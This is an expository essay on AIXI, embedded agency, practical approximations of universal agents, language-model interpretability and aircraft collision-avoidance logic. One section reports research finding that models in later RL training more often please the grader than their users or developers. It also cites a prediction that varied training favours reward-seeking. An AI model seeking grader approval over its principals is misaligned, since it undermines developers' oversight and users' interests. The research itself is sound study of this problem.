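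Part of their criticism concerns scientists who use the razor to select one hypothesis and discard the rest. The universal prior instead keeps every hypothesis that fits the data, but it must favour some over others. If infinitely many programs share a total weight of one, at most a hundred can have a weight of 1% or more, so most must get very little. Mathematics doesn't determine which programs should get the most weight, and Leike and Hutter's bad priors show how much can depend on that choice.

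Dominitz and Manski prefer to start with a set of possible states of the world and eliminate every action that is dominated, meaning that some other action is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. This is the Pareto test again. If the set includes every computable environment, Leike and Hutter's theorem implies that the test eliminates no policy. Anyone who rejects the razor therefore has to use other knowledge to narrow the set, as an engineer does when deciding which situations a robot's rules should cover.

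### The anvil problem

AIXI's prior leaves out the possibility that something in the world could change or destroy the agent, which matters for every real agent. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare two characters. Alexei plays a video game, which he sees on a screen and affects only through a controller. Emmy is part of the world she tries to influence. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same material, and can alter her own mind. AIXI models an agent in Alexei's position. Its prior includes only computable environments, and AIXI is not computable, so none of those environments can contain it.

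AIXI's formula assumes that the agent will always choose the action with the highest expected value at the time. The programs in its prior describe how the world responds to these actions, but none can describe an event that changes how the agent chooses them. Critics have argued that a robot running an approximation of AIXI might drop an anvil on its own computer to see what happens, since in every hypothesis it considers, the robot goes on choosing actions afterwards. Some of these hypotheses predict that the rewards will stop, but the robot may have no evidence that favours them before it drops the anvil.

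Hutter has told Wyeth that he doesn't expect AIXI to do this. He argues that people believed for centuries that their minds were separate from their bodies and mostly got along fine. The two eventually traced their disagreement to different ideas about how AIXI should behave after an action it would not have chosen. The usual version of AIXI treats such an action as if someone else had briefly taken control, so AIXI learns nothing from it about its own computer.

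Wyeth proposed a version of AIXI that ignores the record of its past actions and works out from its observations what it would have done at each step. Suppose this agent controls a robot, and engineers safely interfere with the robot's computer so that its arm moves left after it chose right. The robot will see this and look for laws that explain when its body departs from its choices. It can learn that physical disturbances to a certain box are responsible, and then infer that an anvil falling on the box would probably cause a permanent disturbance. Wyeth proved that if the interference follows a computable rule, this agent does exactly as well as AIXI would in a world whose ordinary laws included the interference.

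The robot has to survive long enough to learn this, so Wyeth expects engineers to supervise its early experience. They could also lower its reward whenever sensors detect a risk of damage, as pain does for people. The formula would then depend on a safety heuristic while the robot knew least. Wyeth also warns that a real approximation of the formula would make better choices as it got more computing power, and might then mistake its own earlier, worse choices for interference. He hasn't been able to prove what it would do in that case.

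### Games in which the agent's code matters

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described a game that an agent can win only by changing its own program. A robot has goods worth $1 and a trader has goods worth $100. After five turns, the robot's score is the value of whatever is in its home square. The trader will give up its goods only if it can see, in a particular part of the robot's memory, a program that will make the robot drop its own goods on the next turn and do nothing else. The trader doesn't have the computing power to simulate a complicated robot, so it requires code that is simple enough to check quickly.

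A short fixed program can win this game. Soares compared it with AIXItl, Hutter's computable variant of AIXI, which considers only programs up to a certain length and running time. AIXItl controls the robot's output but not the rest of its memory, which always contains AIXItl itself, so the trader never sees the program it requires. Soares considered letting AIXItl rewrite its own memory, but the result would no longer be AIXItl, so the theorems about AIXItl would not apply.

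He also gave a more realistic example, in which a robot and its partner each earn 2 if they cooperate. The robot can earn 3 by exploiting its partner, who then gets nothing, but finding out how takes a long calculation that heats the robot's processor. The partner can measure the temperature and will refuse to cooperate with a hot robot, in which case each earns 1. AIXItl works through a vast number of programs before every action, so it is always hot and earns 1. A robot with the rule "cooperate without calculating" earns 2. As well as taking time, calculation here has effects that other agents can observe and respond to. A designer who compares whole programs, as Russell and Subramanian proposed, could include this in each program's score.

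Wyeth thinks such situations almost never arise in practice. People would do badly in them too. If a doctor agreed to treat a patient only when a brain scan showed a certain pattern, most patients could only try to direct their thoughts. Wyeth suggests giving an agent a similar ability by letting an inner version of AIXI choose which calculations an outer program performs. He thinks protecting code from hostile readers belongs to security engineering and cryptography, not to a theory of rational choice.

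This answer is reasonable for the trader, who demands a very specific arrangement of memory, but less convincing for agents that know a lot about one another without reading any code. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that several AI systems may be copies of the same base model, so each can learn something about the others by considering what it would do itself.

### Versions of AIXI that belong to their world

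Even two ordinary AIXI agents can't model each other correctly, because neither is computable and each considers only computable environments. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute addressed this with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. Such an oracle could lead to a paradox like the one in Legg's proof. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself is more likely than not to print 1, then print 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering yes or no at random, with equal probability. The program then prints 1 with probability exactly one half, so neither answer is wrong.

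With a reflective oracle, an agent like AIXI can include other agents like itself among its hypotheses. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) calls this an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach, partly because some reflective oracles are limit computable. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) uses one to construct agents that can learn to play almost as well as possible against one another in any computable game, even if they start without knowing the rules. But these agents still have no limit on their computing time, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is unclear how the agents would treat improvements to themselves.

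A more direct way to put AIXI into its world is to use Solomonoff's method to predict its actions and observations as a single sequence. Researchers had usually assumed this would fail. Wyeth and Hutter found that it can fail even in a world where each observation simply copies the agent's last action, if an adversary chooses the actions. But when they rescaled the predictions so the probabilities always added up to one, the agent's predictions became accurate in every deterministic computable environment. They don't know whether an agent that chose its own actions would ever produce the sequences that cause the failure.

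*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by a group at Google that includes Hutter, develops this idea into a full theory. It replaces AIXI's environments with universes, which contain the agent as well as everything around it. The agent predicts its own actions along with its observations, and treats those actions as evidence about the universe it is in. Its hypotheses can therefore include a universe in which a falling anvil changes how it behaves.

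This changes how the agent acts towards others like it. Suppose two agents each earn 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while an agent that defects alone earns 3 and its partner gets nothing. If an agent regards its partner's choice as independent of its own, defecting always earns it 1 more. If it instead expects the partner to make the same choice with probability *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth *p* + 3(1 − *p*), so it should cooperate if *p* is greater than 0.75. Two copies of the same program can be nearly certain of making the same choice. The universal prior favours such beliefs because a universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two unrelated agents.

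Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound. Supporters of causal decision theory object that an agent should defect because its choice doesn't cause its copy to do anything. Self-prediction also creates a technical problem. Demski and Garrabrant explain that an agent that is certain it won't take an action can't calculate the action's expected value in the usual way, because that would mean dividing by zero. If the agent is only almost certain, it may have little experience of the action and must rely on its prior, as AIXI does under a dogmatic prior. The Google group proves that its agents come to choose nearly the best actions according to their own beliefs, but those beliefs may still be wrong about actions the agents never try.

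The new theory also doesn't solve the problem of size. Its universal agents consider every computable universe and rely on a reflective oracle, but Emmy can't store a complete model of even one universe that contains her. A robot has the same limit, so its designers still have to decide which parts of the world it can safely ignore.

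## Agents built so far: small approximations of AIXI and large trained models

Anyone building a runnable approximation of AIXI must choose which environments to leave out of its prior. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng, Hutter and colleagues, 2009; final version 2011) presented the first workable agent built directly from the formula. The agent replaces AIXI's mixture over all programs with a mixture over small prediction trees, and samples possible futures instead of searching them all.

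### Context trees in place of all programs

The agent records its history as a string of bits and predicts the next bit from the most recent ones. A prediction tree determines how far back it looks. With one such tree, the agent uses only the last bit if that bit is 1, and the last two bits if it is 0. This tree has three leaves, one for each case it distinguishes. At each leaf, the agent counts the zeros and ones that have followed that case so far. After *a* zeros and *b* ones, it assigns a probability of (*b* + ½)/(*a* + *b* + 1) to the next bit being 1. For example, three ones and one zero give 3.5/5, or 0.7.

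Larger trees get less weight, just as longer programs do in the universal prior. A short code describes each tree's shape, with a 1 for each branching and a 0 for each leaf. The tree above has two branchings and three leaves, so its code is five bits long and its weight is 1/32. (Leaves at the greatest depth the designer allows need no symbol.)

The agent has to average the predictions of a vast number of trees. There are 5 possible trees with a depth of up to two, 677 with a depth of up to four, and 458,330 with a depth of up to five. Veness and colleagues used depths of 32 to 96. They could do this because of an older algorithm called context tree weighting. At every node *n*, a tree either stops or splits, and the algorithm gives these two options equal weight:

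$$
P_w(n)=\tfrac12\,P_{\text{stop}}(n)+\tfrac12\,P_w(n_0)\,P_w(n_1)
$$

*P*<sub>stop</sub>(*n*) is the probability that the counting rule assigns to all the bits that have followed the context *n*. The nodes *n*<sub>0</sub> and *n*<sub>1</sub> extend the context one bit further back, and *P<sub>w</sub>* is the average over all trees that could grow from a node. A new bit changes the counts only along the path that matches the most recent bits, so the algorithm can update the exact average over every tree of depth 96 by changing 97 nodes.

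The trees cover far fewer environments than AIXI's programs do. A tree can't represent a rule such as "the reward is behind the door you opened on the first day" once the first day is too far back. If no tree of the permitted depth predicts the environment well, the agent will do badly however long it learns.

### Sampled futures in place of a full search

Even with a simple model of the world, AIXI's search takes too long to complete. One of the test games has 4 actions and 16 possible observations, so there are about 3 × 10<sup>14</sup> ways the next eight cycles could go, even without counting rewards. Veness and colleagues' agent simulated 500 of these futures before each action while it was learning.

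In each simulation, the agent picks an action, draws an observation and a reward at random from its mixture of trees, and continues until it reaches a fixed number of steps. It then averages the total rewards that followed each action. To decide which action to try next at a point it has already visited, it picks the one with the highest value of

$$
\hat V(a)+C\sqrt{\frac{\ln T}{T_a}}
$$

Here *V̂*(*a*) is the average total reward after action *a*, on a scale from 0 to 1. *T* is the number of simulations that have passed through this point, and *T<sub>a</sub>* is the number that chose *a*. The second term favours actions the agent has rarely tried. Suppose 90 of 100 simulations have gone left, with an average of 0.6, and 10 have gone right, with an average of 0.5. If *C* is 1, the scores are 0.83 and 1.18, so the next simulation goes right. If *C* is 0.1, the scores are 0.62 and 0.57, so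 it goes left. Once a simulation goes beyond the points the agent has visited, it chooses its remaining actions at random.

As the number of simulations grows, the estimates approach those of a full search. The agent also revises its beliefs within each simulated future, so it can discover that gathering information before acting is worthwhile, but only if the benefit arrives within the number of steps it simulates.

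### Nine test games

Veness and colleagues tested the agent on nine games. The simplest was a corridor of four squares like the one Kaelbling and colleagues used. Others included the tiger game, tic-tac-toe against a random opponent, and Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck. In rock-paper-scissors, the opponent always repeated rock after winning with it. Unlike the planner of Kaelbling and colleagues, the agent had to learn from experience how each game worked.

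The table shows what the agent needed to play eight of the games at or near the optimal level on an eight-core computer.

| Game | Cycles of experience | Simulations per action | Seconds per action | Average reward per cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 5,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 500 | 0.5 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 25,000 | 10.6 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | 50,000 | 25,000 | 12.6 | 3.97 |
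| 4 × 4 grid | 25,000 | 500 | 0.3 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2,500 | 4.1 | 0.60 |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2.5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 250 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

In the tiger game, the optimal policy is to listen until one side leads by two, which earns about 1.08 per cycle in the long run. The agent scored 1.12 over a test of 5,000 cycles, a difference that chance could explain. So it learned to play about as well as the optimal policy, but it needed 25,000 cycles of experience and more than ten seconds per action.

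The agent did at least as well as two rival learning programs on all eight games. Veness and colleagues also replaced its search with a simpler planner that averages random futures after each possible next action. This planner scored within 0.03 of the original on six games. On the extended tiger game, where the agent must listen while seated and stand up before opening a door, the score fell from 3.97 to −0.97. Veness and colleagues concluded that in most of their games, learning an accurate model mattered more than planning several steps ahead.

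The ninth game was a version of Pacman with about 10<sup>60</sup> states, in which the agent observed only nearby walls, any food or ghosts in its line of sight, and a rough signal of how close food was. It learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts. It did not learn to chase ghosts after eating a power pill, and it sometimes behaved erratically in long empty corridors. Nobody knows the optimal policy for this game, but the agent's score rose with more experience and more search.

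### What the designers chose by hand

The same program learned all nine games, which supports the claim that engineers can build a general agent by approximating AIXI. But Veness and colleagues set several parameters separately for each game, including how many recent bits the trees could use and how many steps ahead the program planned (from 2 in Kuhn poker to 12 in the grid). They also chose how to encode observations and rewards as bits, and used random actions to complete each simulation.

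They had to add a heuristic for exploration, because the agent couldn't plan far enough ahead to account for most of the value of new information. The agent took random actions with a probability that started high and slowly fell. In the tiger game, it fell from 99% to about 8% over 25,000 cycles. Ross and colleagues had criticised this kind of exploration as aimless.

Veness and colleagues admitted that their agent couldn't in practice handle real images or sound, because it would need far too much experience to learn trees large enough to predict them.

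### Later experiments in small worlds

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017) compared several variants of AIXI in mazes on a 10 × 10 grid. The agent sensed only which sides had a wall. It lost 1 point for each step and 10 for hitting a wall, and a hidden dispenser gave 100 points with 75% probability each cycle. The best policy was to find the dispenser and stay there.

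Even these mazes had too many possible layouts for an agent to store a general prior over them. A 6 × 6 grid of empty squares and walls has 2<sup>36</sup>, or about 70 billion, layouts. In one version, Aslanides and colleagues gave the agent the whole map except the dispenser's location, which reduced the hypotheses to 100. In another, the agent kept a separate belief about each square. The AIXI-like agent did significantly better with the second model, although it started with less information. It had more to learn, so it explored more and was less likely to get stuck.

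Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random and acts on it for a while, did worse than the AIXI-like agent. Its long-run guarantee is stronger, but that guarantee assumes unlimited time and exact planning, and the agents could plan only six steps ahead. When Thompson sampling picked a hypothesis that placed the dispenser further away than that, the agent couldn't find a plan that reached it and did nothing useful. The AIXI-like agent considered all the remaining locations together, so it kept moving to unvisited squares. The gap narrowed when both agents could plan ten steps ahead and had the same computing time per action.

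AIXI plans by predicting what the world will do and then searching for a good response. *A Model-Free Universal AI* introduces AIQI, an agent that doesn't plan and instead estimates the value of each action directly, as in most practical reinforcement learning. AIQI uses a mixture of hypotheses about its own future rewards to predict the total reward over the next *H* cycles for each action. It usually takes the action with the highest prediction, but acts at random a small fraction of the time.

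The main theorem is that AIQI, with suitable settings, eventually comes within any chosen margin of the best possible performance, provided one of its hypotheses correctly predicts the rewards that result from AIQI's behaviour. For a margin of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the proof's conditions would require AIQI to look at least 66 cycles ahead, distinguish 1,000 levels of reward and act at random on at most one cycle in a thousand.

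AIQI has a weakness that is relevant to Wyeth's proposal to give an agent a record of earlier interactions. Suppose a game gives a reward of 1 for a correct sequence of actions, 0 for starting the sequence but making a mistake, and 0.3 for a safe first move. If the record comes from a player who completes the sequence only 15% of the time after starting it, AIQI learns that starting it is worth 0.15 and chooses the safe move. That value is correct for the recorded player, but AIQI could earn more by completing the sequence itself. AIXI can use its model of the environment to plan the whole sequence.

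A computable version of AIQI did better than Veness and colleagues' agent when both had the same limited computing time. The tests used three of the games from 2009: rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4 × 4 grid. The AIQI version looked only 2 to 12 cycles ahead and distinguished 9 or 13 levels of reward, so the theorem gives no useful guarantee for it. Researchers have found better ways to approximate universal agents since then, but they still test them in very small worlds.

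### Training networks to predict like Solomonoff

Engineers can also approximate the theory by training a neural network to make good predictions, without specifying how it should make them. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) ran random programs on a universal computer and trained ordinary networks, including transformers, to predict each symbol of the programs' output from the symbols before it.

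A simple example shows why training a network to predict sequences could lead to Solomonoff's method. Suppose half the training sequences come from a fair coin and half from a coin that always lands heads. After one head, the second coin is twice as likely as the first, so the best prediction for another head is 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 1/2, or about 0.83. After five heads, it is about 0.98. The network isn't told which coin produced a sequence, but it can minimise its average error only by giving these probabilities, so it must behave as if it were applying Bayes' rule to the two coins. If the sequences come from random programs instead, the best predictor is Solomonoff's.

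Grau-Moya and colleagues had to limit the length and running time of the programs. They also changed how they sampled programs, which produced interesting programs 137 times as often, and proved that this kind of change can leave the prior universal. Their argument that the networks would converge on Solomonoff's predictor also assumed that a network could represent the predictor and that training would find it. They called these assumptions unrealistic.

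Their clearest test used sequences from random context trees, because context tree weighting gives the best possible predictions for these. The largest transformers and the largest LSTMs, an older type of network, learned from examples to predict as well as this algorithm, which Veness and colleagues had written into their agent. Large transformers trained on the output of random programs also did well on other prediction tasks, and larger networks generally did better. But nobody can measure exactly how close a network comes to Solomonoff's predictor on the programs' output, because that predictor is incomputable.

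Some researchers go further and compare large language models with Solomonoff's predictor. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) considers AIXI a suitable model of advanced agents partly because large networks also tend to favour simple patterns. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects this comparison. The mathematics supports only a loose comparison. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) explains that there is no general equivalence, since a transformer learns a finite set of transformations and doesn't average over programs. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites a 2018 finding by the philosopher Tom Sterkenburg that no computable approximation can have any of the optimality properties of Solomonoff's predictor. One obstacle, which Legg used in his proof,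 is that any computable predictor can do infinitely worse than another that confidently predicts the opposite (*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, 2026).

### Close on average and wrong in rare cases

Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, studied predictors trained to an average loss within η bits of the best possible. They proved that the extra prediction error, averaged over environments, is at most proportional to η. But in a single environment with prior weight *w*, it can be proportional to η/*w*.

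Their proof constructs a predictor that is nearly perfect except after one rare beginning. Suppose the ideal predictor gives the beginning of a particular sequence a probability of 2<sup>−20</sup>, about one in a million. After that beginning, the flawed predictor guesses the next 10,485 symbols as if tossing a coin, even if they follow a simple pattern. These guesses add less than 0.01 bits to its average loss because the beginning is so rare. But in an environment that produces this sequence, the flawed predictor fails on all 10,485 symbols. If that environment's weight is also about one in a million, the ideal predictor's total squared error there is at most about 14, while the flawed one adds more than 5,000.

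A network can therefore do very well on average and still fail badly in a rare environment that has a simple pattern. Li and Teng suggest adding training examples for important tasks that are rare in the original data. They proved that if no environment is more than *C* times as common in use as it was in training, the error is at most proportional to log *C* + *C*η. Adding examples of a neglected task reduces *C* for that task. This is similar to adding a rule by hand after discovering a failure, but the designer supplies examples and the network learns the rule from them.

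### Arithmetic with many heuristics

Researchers who look inside language models often find many narrow mechanisms. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied how several models do simple arithmetic by locating the parts of each network that affected its answers and examining individual neurons there. Many of these neurons responded to a simple pattern, such as a first number within a certain range or an answer with a certain remainder when divided by some number, and slightly raised the probability of the answers that fit.

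Suppose a model has to add 47 and 38. One neuron might raise the score of answers between 80 and 90, another might raise the score of answers that end in 5, and a third might respond to a first number in the forties. No single neuron determines the answer, but together they give 85 the highest score. Nikankin and colleagues tested this account by switching off neurons whose patterns matched a particular problem, which reduced accuracy on that problem more than switching off other neurons did. They concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a memorised table.

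*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) found a similar division of labour in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model instead described the school method of carrying the 1. The component that combined a final 6 with a final 9 was also active in other kinds of text where the model had to add numbers, so at least some of these narrow mechanisms are reusable.

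Other studies found more general methods. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, showed that three language models place numbers along a helix, a spiral that records a number's size and its position in repeating cycles, such as cycles of ten. The models add two numbers largely by combining their positions on the helix. A neuron that favours answers ending in 5 may look like a separate heuristic, but it could be one small part of this method.

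Training can also produce a compact algorithm if the task is simple enough. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer to add numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. It first memorised its training examples and failed on new ones. With much more training, it developed a method based on rotations around a circle and solved almost all the new examples. But the training also penalised large weights, which favoured this more economical method over memorising.

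### One objective, many heuristics

These findings are consistent with the comparison to Solomonoff's predictor. Training rewards a network for its predictions, and many mechanisms can make nearly the same predictions. A network of fixed size can do only a fixed amount of computation per symbol, so it can't test every program. Combining many rules that each need little computation may be the best it can do.

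Li and Teng's result suggests that such a network's predictions could be close to the ideal on average even if its rules left gaps in rare cases, and that those gaps would have little effect on the training loss. The evidence from arithmetic is consistent with this, but it doesn't establish that language models are close to Solomonoff's predictor overall, because a different method of prediction could also be made up of many heuristics.

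Training a network resembles Russell and Subramanian's search for the best program. The designer states one objective and doesn't have to write the heuristics. However, training adjusts the network a little at a time and isn't guaranteed to find the best program. The objective may also reward something the designer didn't want.

Genewein and colleagues report that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about three each year. They attribute this largely to the accumulation of many small improvements to the training process, and less to a few breakthroughs such as the transformer. Engineers have found good ways to pursue the training objective mostly by trial and error, even though the objective itself may fit on one line.

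### What reinforcement learning selects for

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers use reinforcement learning to teach it which actions to take. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behaviour that led to high scores more likely. The model could learn a separate trick for each kind of task, or a general strategy of working out what the grader scores highly.

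*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark and colleagues, Apollo Research and OpenAI, July 2026) tested this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement learning run, which included no safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader favored one thing and its users or developers another, then observed which it followed. Later versions more often did what the grader favored. This suggests that training had strengthened a general tendency to please the grader, since a collection of unrelated tricks would not lead a model to act on a newly learned fact about what the grader favored. But the experiment followed a single run, and other training methods might produce a different result.

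*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij and colleagues, December 2026) gives a mathematical account of why some traits spread during this kind of training. Its framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

A simple count suggests why. If a model succeeds 1,000 times in one environment, a trick that works only there can be reinforced up to 1,000 times. If the 1,000 successes are spread evenly across 100 environments, each local trick can be reinforced at most ten times, while a strategy that works everywhere can still be reinforced up to 1,000 times. Strategies also differ in how often the model tries them and how well they work, so the count shows only the direction of the effect.

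If the prediction is right, more varied training will make agents more like AIXI in pursuing whatever reward they receive. A network could learn this strategy without anyone writing the formula into it, and could still rely on thousands of heuristics to carry it out.

### What agents can do now, and the code around them

A language model becomes an agent when a program called a scaffold passes the model's output to tools and returns the results. The scaffold may also store notes, divide a job among several copies of the model, check their work and decide when to stop. Many of these functions are heuristics that people write by hand.

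Scaffolds made a large difference to early agents. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo special commands for fixing software. One displayed a file 100 lines at a time, and another rejected any edit that contained a syntax error. With this scaffold, the model solved 18% of 300 real programming problems, compared with 11% with an ordinary command line. A year later, members of the same team released a scaffold of about 100 lines of code that provided only a command line. With Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, it solved about 65% of a related set of problems. The two sets differ, and the newer model may have seen some of the problems in training. But better models clearly needed less help with the details of editing a file, which fits Sutton's Bitter Lesson.

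Developers still wrote rules for larger jobs. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a system in which one model delegates research to others. Early versions sometimes started 50 agents for a simple question, so the engineers added instructions to use one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls to find a simple fact, and more than ten agents for complex research. These instructions are a heuristic for deciding how much to calculate, a problem Russell and Subramanian had studied with simple decision rules.

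By late 2026, agents were doing far larger jobs. Genewein and colleagues list a proof that solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can blow up in finite time, and the translation of a 500,000-line program into another programming language in under two weeks. AI systems also found, confirmed and drafted fixes for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that could give users unauthorised privileges. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes proof for 88 hours, roughly a century of agent time in total.

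No approximation of AIXI has come close to work of this kind. The agents that can do it began as networks with a simple training objective, and nobody wrote down the steps of the proof or the translation for them. They still depend on software that people designed, such as tools for running code and for sharing results among thousands of agents. Reliable checks are especially useful. A proof checker can reject a wrong step however persuasive it looks, and a compiler can reject code that breaks the rules of its language. Neither contains a method for finding the answer, so a better model doesn't make them obsolete. When no such check exists, as in deciding whether a research question is worth asking, the developer has to rely on human judgement or on another model that may make similar mistakes.

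## A real comparison: hand-written and optimised rules for avoiding aircraft collisions

Airliners carry a system that warns pilots when another aircraft comes too close and tells them to climb or descend. One such system is the current Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS II), which follows rules that people wrote and revised over decades. Another is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), which looks up its advice in a table that a computer derived from a model of how aircraft behave and a list of penalties for unwanted events. Both systems work from similar partial information and give similar advice, so researchers can test the two approaches on the same task.

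### How TCAS II works

Aviation authorities worldwide require TCAS on large commercial aircraft as a backup to air traffic control. TCAS sends radio signals to the transponders of nearby aircraft and uses the replies to track their distance, direction and altitude. The distance is accurate, but the direction is not, and the altitude may be rounded to the nearest 25 or 100 feet. TCAS must estimate how fast the other aircraft is climbing from successive altitude reports, and it can't observe what the other pilot intends to do.

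TCAS's basic method is to extrapolate in a straight line. It divides the distance between two aircraft by their closing speed to estimate the time until they meet (Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues, 2010, *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*). Two aircraft 5 nautical miles apart and closing at 600 knots have 30 seconds. TCAS modifies this estimate to allow for the possibility that the other aircraft might accelerate towards its own, and it does a similar calculation for altitude. The threshold for an alert rises from 15 seconds at low altitude to 35 seconds at high altitude (Stroeve, *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*). The pilot may then hear an instruction to climb or descend at 1,500 feet per minute, or a milder one such as "do not climb". TCAS can later strengthen or reverse this advice.

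Aircraft often don't fly straight, so engineers added many heuristics. They simulated large numbers of encounters, studied the ones that went badly, changed the rules by hand and ran the simulations again. The resulting system has greatly reduced the risk of collision, but its specification is 744 pages long.

The rules became hard to revise. Kochenderfer's team reported that nobody could justify some of them any more, and that an attempt to correct one part had unexpected effects on others. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that version 7.1 took nearly six years to develop and validate, although it contained only a few changes. The rules also depended on particular sensors and on how controllers separated traffic. More than 80% of recorded US alerts came during normal operations, and about half came when aircraft were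 passing 500 feet above or below each other as planned.

### How ACAS X computes its advice

In 2009 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began formal research on ACAS X. Engineers would specify how aircraft behave and what the system should achieve, and a computer would derive the advice to pilots. *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2013) describes how a prototype did this.

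The prototype represents an encounter with five variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they may come dangerously close, and the state of any advice to the pilot. The designers chose 31 values for the first variable, 25 for each vertical speed, 41 for the time and 19 for the advice, which gives about 15 million possible states. A probabilistic model gives the chance of moving from each state to another, allowing for random changes in vertical speed and for pilots who take about five seconds to respond.

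The designers also assigned a penalty to each kind of event. A near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, has a penalty of 1. An alert has a penalty of 0.0025, a reversal 0.008 and a strengthening 0.009. One near collision therefore counts as much as 400 alerts. If an alert carried no other penalties, it would be worthwhile whenever it reduced the probability of a near collision by more than 0.25 percentage points.

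The computer finds the advice with the lowest expected total cost by dynamic programming, which works backwards from the end of an encounter:

$$
J_k(s)=\min_a\Big[C(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,J_{k-1}(s')\Big]
$$

*J<sub>k</sub>*(*s*) is the lowest expected cost over the next *k* steps from state *s*. *C*(*s*,*a*) is the immediate cost of advice *a* in state *s*, and *T*(*s*,*a*,*s′*) is the probability that state *s′* comes next. The calculation works backwards, starting with *J*<sub>0</sub> = 0 and adding one step at a time. AIXI's formula also works backwards, but here the laws are known and there are few enough states for a computer to finish the calculation. The result is a table with the expected cost of each permitted piece of advice in each state.

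In flight, the system keeps a belief state, which is a set of possible states with weights. For each option, it looks up the penalty in every one of these states and takes the weighted average. Suppose the other aircraft is either slightly above or slightly below. Advising a descent has a penalty of 0.01 if it is above and 0.30 if it is below, while waiting has a penalty of 0.10 either way. If the system gives "above" an 80% probability, the average penalty for descending is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.068, which is better than waiting. At 60%, the average is 0.126, so the system waits.

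This is a shortcut, used because solving the full POMDP would take too much computation. The table's costs are calculated as if the system will know the exact state from the next step onwards. In the tiger game, an agent using the same shortcut would open a door as soon as it was more than 90% sure. This matches the optimal policy in the original game, but in the version with less accurate hearing the agent would open a door at a lead of four instead of the optimal five. The loss is probably small for ACAS X, since its advice does little to improve the sensors' measurements.

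### The rules that people added

The designers also wrote rules that add penalties during flight. One gives advice to descend an infinite penalty when the aircraft is near the ground. Others prevent two equipped aircraft from both climbing or both descending. If they choose the same direction at the same moment, the one with the lower transponder address keeps its choice, as in TCAS.

These coordination rules greatly reduced the risk of a near collision in simulation. Asmar and Kochenderfer simulated encounters between two aircraft with ACAS X and measured the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near collision with the system divided by the probability without it. The ratio was 4.9% with no coordination and 0.33% with all the added rules. The hand-written system, TCAS, had a ratio of 0.88%, so the risk with the optimised table and no coordination was more than five times as high as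 with TCAS.

Encounters with several aircraft also required a heuristic. Each extra aircraft adds at least three variables, so adding just one would increase the table from 15 million states to about 480 billion at the same level of detail. ACAS X instead looks up the costs for each threat separately and combines them, for example by judging each option by its highest cost for any one threat.

People also adjusted the penalties repeatedly. Holland and colleagues describe nine versions over fifteen months. The first version reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS, and in one simulation it gave ten reversals in 21 seconds and still failed to prevent a near collision. The team raised the penalty for a reversal and made the penalty for a second one infinite. The first three versions also issued instructions to climb or descend more often than TCAS did, so the team added a penalty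 that grew with the change in vertical speed the advice required.

TCAS's engineers had also looked for bad encounters and corrected them, but they had to edit rules that affected one another. The ACAS X team could change a cost and recompute the whole table. The nine versions suggest that the optimised system was easier to revise, though they aren't directly comparable with the six years for TCAS 7.1, which included validation for use.

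### Collision risk, alerts and reversals

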